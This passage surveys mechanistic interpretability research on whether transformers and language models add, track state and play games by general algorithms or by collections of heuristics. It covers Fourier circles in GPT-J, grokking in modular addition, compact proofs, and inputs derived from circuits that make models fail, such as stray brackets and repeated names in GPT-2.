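Circles do not explain everything in the models. One of the 28 neurons signals an even sum but responds only when both numbers are even, so it misses the even sums of two odd numbers. Nikankin and colleagues' neuron for subtractions with results divisible by 8 is harder to explain, because circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 cannot distinguish 96, which is divisible by 8, from 196, which is not. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark found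 that the helix of the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J. They noted that Nikankin and colleagues' Llama neurons looked different from those they had found in GPT-J, and suggested that Llama probably uses a modified method.

The accounts conflict more directly over the attention heads. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the heads contribute most to finding remainders, while the other two groups concluded that the heads mainly move numbers around and the MLPs do the adding. The extra training that Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-2-XL may explain the difference. Results can differ even between experiments on the same model. GPT-J got 23% of additions right with Nikankin and colleagues' bare prompts and numbers up to 300, but 80.5% when Kantamneni and Tegmark used smaller numbers and added an instruction to output only a number.

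Some of the dispute is about the word "heuristic". A rule of thumb, such as choosing the number with the larger first digit, sometimes gives a wrong answer. A neuron that promotes the numbers 150 to 180 exactly when the result is in that range is never wrong, but it only narrows down the answer. If enough such neurons reliably covered every problem in a domain, together they would be a general algorithm for that domain. The neurons in Llama3-8B fall short of this because they miss some of the problems that fit their rules. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) avoids some of the ambiguity by defining its heuristics from the task before examining any neurons. It then measures how well each heuristic, and the correct rule, predicts the model's answers.

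Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, and could change one digit of an answer by altering the matching group. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers and wrote the answer one digit at a time. They argue that the model estimates how much the columns to the right contribute to each column, and carries the whole-number part of that estimate. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens and units contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 to the hundreds column, so the carry is 1. Errors occur mostly when the contribution is close to a whole number, where a little noise can change the carry. On this account, the model follows the correct procedure imprecisely and its errors come from carrying, a cause that Kantamneni and Tegmark had ruled out for GPT-J on a much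 easier task.

Finding circles in a model's representations of numbers does not settle whether it uses heuristics or a general algorithm. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports wave-like representations in six models from three families, although *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found an exception in OLMo 2 32B. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) shows that models with similar-looking representations of numbers can still have learned fundamentally different things. The representations also depend on training. Zhou and colleagues found no Fourier features in a GPT-2-XL trained on addition alone, which reached 94.4% accuracy and whose wrong answers were often off by one. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model trained on multiplication that represents each carry explicitly,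 and suggests that large language models may not do so because their training data never required it. In November 2026, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reported that researchers still disagreed over whether language models reason abstractly or rely on memorisation and heuristics, and said a mixture of both was likely.

Three kinds of evidence would help decide between rotation and a looser collection of rules. One, still missing, is a demonstration that particular neurons multiply the signals from the two numbers as the trigonometric identity requires. Feucht and colleagues found a hint of this in questions about months, weekdays and hours, where about 17 of their 28 neurons took one number through one set of input weights and the other number through a second set, then multiplied the results. In ordinary addition, however, all 28 neurons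 mixed the two numbers in both sets.

Another test would be to fit a wave to each neuron's activity on half of all addition problems and use it to predict the activity on the rest. The predictions must hold for every problem if the model adds by rotation, but could fail on any of them if it learned separate rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested predictions on left-out numbers for the representation of a single number, but not for the neurons that combine two.

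The third is the pattern of mistakes. Imprecise rotation should produce errors that follow the periods of the circles and occur throughout the range of problems, while rules with gaps should produce errors that cluster where the rules respond poorly. GPT-J's many errors of exactly 10 support rotation, but most of the detailed evidence for separate rules comes from Llama3-8B. Researchers would therefore need to test both predictions on the same model and prompts.

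## Testing whether a mechanism is general

Four tests can help to show whether a mechanism, such as the one behind Llama3-8B's arithmetic, is one general method or a collection of separate rules:

| Test | Why a general algorithm should pass |
|---|---|
| One intermediate variable serves all inputs | An algorithm takes every input through the same steps, while separate heuristics can reach their answers by separate routes |
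| Swapping that variable between two inputs changes the answer as the algorithm predicts | The later steps use the variable's value and ignore where it came from |
| A description of the mechanism is much shorter than a table of its answers | A few instructions cover every case, while a list of special cases grows with the number of cases |
| Accuracy holds as inputs grow longer | An algorithm can repeat its steps, while stored cases run out |

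Each test has a weak point, and a mechanism that passes one can fail another.

### Modular addition

The clearest positive case is modular addition, in which totals wrap round at some number p. With p = 7, adding 5 and 4 gives 2, because 9 is 2 more than 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used p = 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these and tested it on the rest.

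The network gives every possible answer c a score and picks the highest. Nanda and colleagues found that the score is close to a weighted sum of waves of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where k, the frequency, is a whole number. Each wave reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which happens when c is the right answer. For p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the waves take these values:

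| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

All three waves peak at 2 and largely cancel out elsewhere. Using several waves protects against small errors, as the circles in GPT-J do. With p = 113 and only k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

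To compute these waves, the network has to multiply signals from a by signals from b. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this step in GPT-J, but the researchers could see it in this network. For frequency 14, one direction in the MLP's activity was close to 44.6 cos·cos − 43.6 sin·sin, which nearly matches the trigonometric identity for adding two angles.

The shared variable in this network is the sum a + b. Ten directions in the MLP's activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, represent it for every question. Keeping only those directions halved the network's *loss*, a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. Removing them and keeping everything else raised the loss to 5.27. A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of 4.73, so the rest of the network could not do the task.

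### From memorising to calculating

The same network had begun by memorising. It quickly learned the training questions but did badly on other questions for thousands of epochs (passes through the training set), before its accuracy on them rose sharply to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues studied it by measuring the loss at many points during training, both with the five key frequencies removed and with everything else removed.

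| Epochs | Phase | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | The network learned the training answers without using the key frequencies |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | It came to depend on the key frequencies even for training questions, but its test loss stayed high |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | The memorised answers faded, and test performance suddenly improved |

The training included *weight decay*, which steadily pushes a network towards smaller weights. Once the algorithm worked, weight decay favoured it over the memorised answers because it needs smaller weights. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks never switched to the algorithm.

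During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, anyone relying on test scores would have concluded that the network was only memorising. Test scores can therefore fail to reveal a developing algorithm as well as a heuristic.

### Two general algorithms for the same task

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with p = 59 and found that some used a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza. They call the method of adding angles the Clock. Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers on a circle.

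The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 6 + 10 all give 4. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie between the centre and the 2. The midpoint of 6 and 10 lies between the centre and the 8, on the same line. The line therefore identifies the answer, and each possible answer has its own line. Finding the line does not require multiplication, only an absolute value, which is easy for simple neurons to compute. The score is

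|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is the same for every c, so it cannot change which answer scores highest unless it is zero. It is zero only when the midpoint of the two numbers is the centre of the circle, which means they are exactly opposite each other, like 5 and 11 on a clock face. No two numbers are exactly opposite when p is odd, so with p = 59 the Pizza is as general as the Clock.

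In a real network, however, numbers that are nearly opposite give scores so close together that noise can determine which is higher. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, and with all of them it was 100%. Each circle has its own frequency and arranges the numbers differently, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one can be close together on another. A single circle behaves like a heuristic that fails on a known set of inputs, but several together can cover the whole domain.

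Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, while those with fixed, uniform attention tended to learn the Pizza. Many used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy, and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones, arranged the numbers in circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single abstract algorithm underlies this variety. Whether or not it is right, failing to find the Clock in a network does not show that the network relies on heuristics.

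### Swapping a variable between two inputs

Activation patching shows that a part of a model affects its answer. An *interchange intervention* is a stricter version, in which the investigator first states an algorithm and uses it to predict the exact answer each swap of activations should produce. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and applies it to several tasks. In one task, a language model must say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for whether the price is above the lower bound and one for whether it is below the upper bound. It answers "yes" only if both are true.

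With bounds of $5 and $10, the correct answer is "no" for both a $12 item, which is above the lower bound but not below the upper one, and a $3 item, which is below the upper bound but not above the lower one. A researcher can run the model on the $12 item but replace its internal representation of "below the upper bound" with the one from the $3 item. Both variables should then be true, and the model should output "yes". If the replacement had merely carried over a finished answer from the $3 item, the model would still output "no".

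*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such pairs on which the model's answer after the swap matches the algorithm's:

accuracy = (1/N) × (number of matching answers in N pairs).

Huang and colleagues look for where a model stores a variable by searching for directions in its activity rather than whole neurons. The search replaces the activity along those directions with the values from the other input and leaves the rest unchanged. It adjusts the directions to make these swaps succeed, so high accuracy is convincing only on input pairs that the search did not use. Critics also object that a flexible enough search could find a match in a model that does not follow the algorithm.

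The choice of pairs can hide an exception. Suppose a model uses the variable for 90% of inputs and a special rule for the other 10%. In 81% of random pairs, the model will use the variable for both inputs, and the swap may fail in the remaining 19%. If the investigator collects only ordinary inputs, the accuracy could be perfect. Pairs should therefore combine ordinary inputs with unusual ones, such as very large prices or unfamiliar currencies.

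A successful swap also gives little evidence of how the model calculated the variable. A model could use a general comparison or many special rules to work out whether a price is below the upper bound, and it would store the same result either way.

### Short descriptions and compact proofs

A full table for modular addition with p = 113 has 12,769 entries, and its size grows with the square of p. Five frequencies and a formula can replace it. But a heuristic such as "pick the number with the larger first digit" can have an even shorter description. A short description is evidence of a general algorithm only if it also accounts for the right answers across the whole domain.

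A *compact proof* measures brevity and accuracy together. It is a calculation on a network's weights that gives a lower bound on the network's accuracy over all inputs, and its length is the amount of computation it takes. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on 151 small transformers that name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to check them all.

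These networks attend more to larger numbers and then copy the numbers they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention.

Understanding the mechanism lets a proof skip most inputs. In the input 12, 7, 30, 21, for example, the last number matters separately because the network gives its answer from that position. Attention produces a weighted average, so a mixture of 12 and 7 cannot distort the output more than the worse of the two would alone. If the network is right on the sequences that contain only 30, 21 and 12, and on those that contain only 30, 21 and 7, it must also be right on the mixture. The proof therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs also use the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size.

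| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences of at most three different numbers | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the way attention grows with size | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The middle proof is about four million times shorter than the exhaustive check, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The shortest proof guarantees a much lower accuracy for the same networks. Where part of a network is unexplained, a proof has to assume the worst case for that part. Small unexplained errors in different parts can then add up in the proof, even if they mostly cancel out in practice. Some short proofs could guarantee an accuracy of only about 0.0003%.

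This is why a network that used unrelated heuristics should be hard to verify with a short proof. The heuristics would interact differently on different inputs, and without a simple account of those interactions, the proof would have to check them individually or assume the worst case. Gross and colleagues did not test such a network, so this is an inference from their results on unexplained errors. Among proofs of similar length, they found tighter guarantees for networks that more closely fitted the simplified description. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade any explanation of a mechanism for accuracy and simplicity.

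A failure to find a short proof or description may reflect what the investigator has overlooked. Networks that learn modular multiplication seemed to use a confusing mixture of all frequencies, which suggested a method quite unlike the one for addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the confusion came from analysing them with the waves that suit addition. With p = 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 once totals wrap round:

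| Power of 3 | 3⁰ | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Multiplication modulo 7 can be done by writing each number as a power of 3 and adding the exponents modulo 6. For example, 5 and 4 are 3⁵ and 3⁴ modulo 7. Their exponents add up to 9, which is 3 modulo 6, and 3³ is 6 modulo 7, the same as 5 × 4. When the researchers sorted the numbers by exponent, they found that the networks use a few clean frequencies and reduce multiplication to addition. Before anyone found this ordering, a test based on description length would have wrongly counted against the networks.

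### Whether accuracy holds on longer inputs

Modular addition has a fixed number of possible questions, but many tasks allow inputs of any length. A simple example is working out whether a light is on after a series of instructions, each either "press the switch" or "do nothing". A program can go through the instructions in order and remember only the light's current state. Such a program is a *finite automaton*, a system with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them.

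A transformer has a fixed number of layers, often far fewer than the instructions it reads, so it cannot give each instruction its own layer. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved that it can take a *shortcut*, an exact method that uses many fewer layers than there are instructions. For any finite automaton, it can combine neighbouring instructions into pairs, then fours, then eights, so seven rounds are enough for 100 instructions. For a light switch that flips with each press, an even shorter method is to count the presses and check whether the total is odd.

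Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 random symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99% of answers right on new sequences of the same kind. The models could not have done this by memorising sequences, because they saw at most a million of the astronomical number possible.

The models did worse when the researchers changed how often the switch was pressed, even when the sequences stayed the same length. They probably counted the presses and had learned which totals are odd only for the totals they had seen in training. In 100 random instructions, about 50 are presses, and a total of 80 or more occurs less than once in a billion sequences, so a training set of a million would almost certainly contain no such sequence. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Recurrent networks, which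 process one symbol at a time and update a stored state, remained perfectly accurate in both experiments.

The method would have been exact if these models had fully learned it, but they learned one of its steps only for common cases, which made it a heuristic. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by training transformers to write down each intermediate state and give more weight to recent symbols. Those models learned the step-by-step method and stayed accurate on longer sequences.

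A model can fail on longer inputs for reasons unrelated to its mechanism. A transformer labels every position in its input, and one trained on 100 positions has had no training on the label for position 101. Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by randomly shifting the labels during training, so that training covered all of them. Accuracy on longer sequences improved but remained imperfect, so unfamiliar labels explained only part of the failure.

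Task difficulty also matters. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides state-tracking tasks into classes, from those where recorded information never changes to those where the state can change in any way. A model that handles long inputs in an easy class may still fail in a harder one.

### Two ways to keep track of shuffled objects

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied one of the harder tasks, in which a model reads a series of instructions for reordering three or five objects and gives the order after each instruction. The researchers found that each model, trained on sequences of 100 instructions, learned one of two mechanisms.

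The *associative* mechanism combines neighbouring instructions into longer and longer stretches, much like the pairs, fours and eights that Liu and colleagues describe. The *parity-associative* mechanism first computes whether the instructions so far amount to an odd or even number of two-object swaps. This halves the number of possible orders, from six to three for three objects and from 120 to 60 for five. The model then identifies the correct order among those left by a process similar to the associative one. Parity is always correct but gives only part of the answer, like the neurons in Llama3-8B that respond to a range of results.

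To tell the mechanisms apart, Li and colleagues worked out what patching and probing should show for each. In a parity-associative model, a probe should detect the parity in early layers, well before the full order. In most of the associative models, the probe could not detect the parity in any layer, and in the rest it did so only at the end. Patching and probing always indicated the same mechanism for a given model. Li and colleagues call these patterns "necessary, but not sufficient" evidence, because a different, more complicated mechanism might also produce them.

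Neither the associative nor the parity-associative models had learned a procedure that works at any length. Both types were perfectly accurate up to roughly the training length, and then their accuracy fell steeply. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity-associative models did. The parity-associative models could still give the right parity at lengths where they no longer gave the right order, so the second stage was the weak one.

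A difference in the order of the training data was enough to determine which mechanism a model learned, so a second copy of a model, trained in almost the same way, may fail at a different input length. Training models to predict parity alone first led them to learn the parity-associative mechanism, even if their type would otherwise have favoured the associative one.

### Othello and chess

Games are harder cases because a network can combine a general-looking variable with many local rules. Othello-GPT is a transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Earlier researchers found that such a model tracks the state of the board, although it never sees one. A 2024 post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, which Li and colleagues cite, argues that the model works out this state using many small rules.

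The two findings are compatible because the model can use the board state as one variable for all positions, and swapping it can have the predicted effects, even if the model fills in the board square by square with rules that each cover a few situations. The first two tests would then show that the mechanism for choosing moves is general, but miss the gaps in the mechanism for tracking the board. The description-length test would be more informative, because a short statement of Othello's capture rule would not describe what the model does.

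The chess program Leela has an algorithm-like mechanism that operates in some positions. Leela normally combines a neural network with a search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and asked whether the network itself considers future moves. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker network does not. In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again.

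The researchers corrupted the network's activity on one square of the board at a time. Corrupting the square where the player's second move would land had an average effect large enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. On a logarithmic scale, this effect was 1.88, compared with 0.55 for the most influential unrelated square. They also trained a probe that identified the player's second move with 92% accuracy, while the same kind of probe reached 15% on an untrained network. They found that one attention head carries information from the second move's square back to the first move's.

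Jenner and colleagues chose difficult positions that the network gets right, so their results show only that it sometimes looks ahead. They also did not describe the calculation precisely enough to predict its result in a new position. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can consider positions up to seven moves ahead and more than one line of play. But its use of look-ahead varied greatly between positions, which is evidence against a single procedure that handles every input.

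*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeated these tests on 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers found a good move that the final output rejected. The look-ahead mechanism was still working. A probe could identify the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. In 63% of the puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, and only the final block of neurons displaced it. The study also calculated that Leela's training procedure would have put, on average, 93% of the weight on the correct move in these positions, so the mistakes did not come from a badly chosen training goal.

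The paper also cites work that found planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. It notes that such studies have mostly examined how these mechanisms succeed. Leela's failures show why an investigator has to trace a mechanism all the way to the network's final output. Swapping a future move between two positions might change the middle layers exactly as expected if the network looks ahead, yet leave the chosen move unchanged because a preference for safe play in later layers overrides it.

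## Deriving from a mechanism the inputs on which it will fail

Once an investigator has traced a mechanism all the way to a model's output, the next step is to work out which inputs will make it fail before testing them. As with evolutionary traps, these are inputs on which a cue no longer predicts the right answer.

An input can break the connection between a cue and the thing it stands for in four ways. It can exaggerate the cue, as with the gulls' oversized green eggs. It can supply the cue without the thing, as with a strip of cardboard that moves like a worm. It can remove or weaken the cue while keeping the thing. Or it can fall outside the range in which the two go together, for example by being much longer than anything in the training data.

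Correctly predicting a failure from a mechanism is better evidence for that mechanism than explaining the failure afterwards, because the prediction could have been wrong. After seeing a model fail, an investigator can usually find something inside it that seems to account for the failure.

### Counting brackets by averaging

In the clearest example, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then had few connections, which made them easier to follow. To find the circuit for a task, they switched off as many parts as they could without letting performance fall below a set level. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, *dense* models that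 predicted code equally well.

One of the tasks was to finish a Python list. A flat list, such as [1, 2, 3], ends with one closing bracket, and a list of lists, such as [[1, 2], [3, 4]], ends with two. A general algorithm would keep a running count, adding one for every opening bracket and subtracting one for every closing bracket. The model uses a different method:

1. Every opening bracket switches on a signal at its own position.
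2. An attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far. Most heads give some tokens more weight than others, but this one weights them all about equally.
3. A later head compares the average with a threshold. If the average is higher, the model closes the list with two brackets.

The cue is therefore the share of tokens that are opening brackets. If b of the n tokens so far are opening brackets, the model treats the list as nested when b/n exceeds the threshold. This works as long as lists have similar lengths, because nested lists contain more opening brackets. Gao and colleagues give no number for the threshold, and in the real model the change from one answer to the other is gradual. With an illustrative threshold of 0.15, the rule gives these answers:

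| Derivation | Input | Share of opening brackets | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nested list, 10 tokens | 2/10 = 0.20 | Nested (right) |
| None | Flat list, 11 tokens | 1/11 = 0.09 | Flat (right) |
| Supply the cue without the thing | The same flat list after a stray opening bracket | 2/12 = 0.17 | Nested (wrong) |
| Exaggerate the cue | Flat list of 20 tokens after three stray brackets | 4/23 = 0.17 | Nested (wrong) |
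| Weaken the cue and keep the thing | Nested list, 20 tokens | 2/20 = 0.10 | Flat (wrong) |
| Leave the usual range | Flat list, 6 tokens | 1/6 = 0.17 | Nested (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues tried two of these attacks on the real model. They put unmatched opening brackets in a code comment before a flat list, and the model closed the list with two brackets. They also made a nested list very long, and the model closed it with only one. They derived both failures from the circuit before testing them, but they do not say how often either attack works.

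The errors on long lists closely followed the strength of the averaged signal, as expected if the extra tokens dilute it. They occurred in the complete model as well as the extracted circuit. This matters because the researchers had simplified the circuit by hand and left out parts that seemed redundant.

The formula suggests a stricter test, which Gao and colleagues do not report. Putting two stray brackets before the 20-token nested list would raise the share from 0.10 to 4/22, or 0.18, and the model should then get the answer right. If the model just did badly on long lists, adding brackets would not help.

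Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. They may average brackets too, but the researchers did not work out how these models do the task, and other mechanisms could also fail on long lists.

The method takes a lot of labor and computing power. Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted, which they had chosen for looking simple. Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, so the researchers consider it infeasible to fully interpret the most capable models this way. Other methods have not explained much more. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs.

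### Carries that start too far to the right

A person adding on paper starts with the units digit, but a language model that writes one digit at a time has to start with the leftmost. To answer 147 + 256, it must first write the hundreds digit, which is 3 or 4 depending on whether the tens carry. The tens add up to 9, so they carry only if the units do. The units add up to 13, so both carry and the answer is 403.

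In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) proposed that language models look only one column ahead when adding. They had already seen accuracy fall when models added more numbers, so the rule did not predict this failure in advance. They got the idea from probes trained on the activations of Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B just before each model wrote the first digit of a three-digit answer. The probes recovered the hundreds digit well, the tens digit less well, and the units digit less than 24% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance.

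To state the rule exactly, let t be the total of the digits in the next column, and let m be the largest carry that could reach that column from its right. The carry into the current column is then one of two values:

⌊t/10⌋ or ⌊(t + m)/10⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the values are the same, the rule knows the carry. If they differ, it picks one at random. When a model adds two numbers, m is 1, and the values differ only if t is 9. For 147 + 256 they are 0 and 1, so the rule gets the first digit wrong half the time.

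Baeumel and colleagues tested this prediction on five sets of 100 sums. The table shows how often each model got the first digit right.

| Total of the tens digits | Carry from the units | Example | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 9 | No | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% |
| Less than 9 | Yes | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% |
| 10 or more | No | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% |
| 9 | Yes | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% |
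| 9 | No | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% |

The errors occurred where the rule had predicted them, but there were fewer than if the models had ignored the units. A model that did so would average about 50% over the last two rows whichever way it guessed, because only the units distinguish them. Mistral averaged 74% and Gemma about 84%, so both must use some information about the units. The probes also support this, since they did better than chance on the units digit.

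Baeumel and colleagues also calculated that the rule should get 97.4% of first digits right overall, because it has to guess only when the digits add up to 9, which is one of the 19 possible totals from 0 to 18. Gemma scored 97.1% and Mistral 94.6%. However, the calculation treats the 19 totals as equally likely, and 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9. On random sums the rule should therefore score 95%, so Gemma's close match is partly a coincidence.

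Looking one column ahead becomes less reliable as a model adds more numbers. With four numbers, m is 3, and the rule has to guess whenever t ends in 7, 8 or 9, so it should score 85% on random digits. When the prompt included one solved example, Gemma scored about 91% and Mistral about 81%. Without an example, Gemma scored less than 20% on sums of eight or more numbers, where the rule should still be right more than half the time. Something else must go wrong on those sums, and Baeumel and colleagues suspect that the models saw few of them in training.

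Llama-3-8B, which writes a three-digit answer as a single token, got almost all of the three-digit sums right. But Baeumel and colleagues predicted that it would make the same kind of mistake at the boundary between tokens. To answer 111,382 + 111,634, the model has to write 223 before it writes 016. The hundreds digits add up to 9, so they carry into the thousands only because the tens carry into the hundreds. As predicted, accuracy on the thousands digit fell sharply for such sums. Baeumel and colleagues did not test whether larger models look further ahead.

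A tiny model that only does addition has a similar weakness. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers. They concluded that it combines three pieces of information for each digit of the answer:

- the total in that column;
- whether the next column to the right produces a carry or adds up to 9;
- whether the column after that produces a carry.

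This is enough for 45 + 55, where the carry crosses one column that adds up to 9. In 445 + 555 the carry crosses two such columns, and the model is unreliable on sums like this. Random digits produce this pattern in any given three columns only about once in 220 sums.

It is unclear whether Quirke and Barez predicted this failure. They write in their introduction that analysis predicted it and experiments confirmed it, but in a later section they present it as something they found in the training curves.

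The model's wrong answers also give reason to doubt the published pseudocode. For 555 + 446, which is 1001, the pseudocode gives 0001, because only the thousands digit misses the carry. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports the model's answer as 0901, the answer a rule that looks only one column ahead would produce. Both rules predict an error on this sum, so an investigator has to compare the exact wrong answers to tell them apart.

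Quirke and colleagues then trained 46 models with at least two layers, mostly two or three, and added many long carries to the training data. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million questions. In the accurate models that do addition, the researchers found parts that sort columns into three kinds: those that produce a carry, those that cannot, and those that add up to 9 and so are undecided. Whether an undecided column carries depends on the column to its right, and if that one is also undecided, on the one after it. In 555 + 446, the first two columns are undecided and the last produces a carry, so the answer starts with 1.

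This procedure works however many columns the carry crosses, so it is a general algorithm for numbers of the length the model handles. KataGo, by contrast, remained vulnerable to new kinds of ring after training on ring positions. The extra training examples may not fully explain the addition models' success, because the new models also had more layers than the old one.

### When both names repeat

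*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) is an early example of researchers using a circuit to design an attack on a language model. It examined how GPT-2 small completes passages such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is Mary. Some attention heads detect that John appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name. The circuit relies on repetition, which normally marks the person who is giving something.

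The researchers therefore supplied the cue for the wrong person by inserting the sentence "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice. GPT-2 preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of these passages, compared with 0.7% of ordinary ones. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase.

This failure was predicted from the circuit, but the circuit explains only part of it. If repetition were GPT-2's only cue, it could not distinguish the two names and would be wrong about half the time. *Interpretability in the Wild* acknowledges that some heads also respond to the second "Mary", a behavior the original analysis had not covered. It adds that a determined person could have found such simple examples without the circuit.

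*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that the published circuit, running alone, does better than the full GPT-2 model when both names repeat. To isolate the circuit, the original researchers had cut the connections that carry information from the second "Mary" to the heads that detect repeated names. Those heads receive information only from the second "John", so the circuit still chooses Mary. Restoring the missing connections brought its performance closer to GPT-2's. An investigator who used the isolated circuit to predict GPT-2's errors would have underestimated this failure, even though the circuit's verbal description had suggested it.

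The same problem affects GPT-2's ordinary errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested several circuits for this task, including the published one, while fixing everything outside each circuit at its average activity. The circuits chose the same name as GPT-2 on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts GPT-2 got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The published circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956, yet it reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. Faithfulness depends on GPT-2's average performance, which the errors hardly affect because they are so rare on this task.

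Circuits can also miss errors that are common. Zhang and colleagues looked for circuits in Gemma-2 using multiple-choice science questions, 38% of which the model got wrong. One circuit they found reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for attention heads that the published GPT-2 circuit had left out, and restored the ones that helped the circuit reproduce GPT-2's errors. On 26,000 new prompts, of which GPT-2 got 225 wrong, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%. Its agreement with GPT-2's right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The researchers chose the heads using known errors, so the extended circuit was at first an explanation after the fact, but the results on new prompts show that it also applies to errors outside the search.

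### Finding objects that mislead an image classifier

Researchers can also predict failures without tracing a circuit, by searching for an artificial cue that strongly affects a model and then looking for a natural object that shares it. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) used this approach on ResNet50, a convolutional network that classifies photographs.

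The researchers used an image generator to make small patches that caused the network to mistake bees for flies. Many of the patches contained coloured circles, which suggested that the network would classify a bee pictured with colourful balls as a fly. They then pasted a picture of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network had given "bee" a probability of 55% for the original photograph, and it gave "fly" 97% with the traffic light added.

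The researchers had the idea before they tested it, but they published a favourable selection of examples. They tried up to ten natural images for nearly every attack, tested each attack on 50 photographs, and showed the six on which it had the greatest effect.

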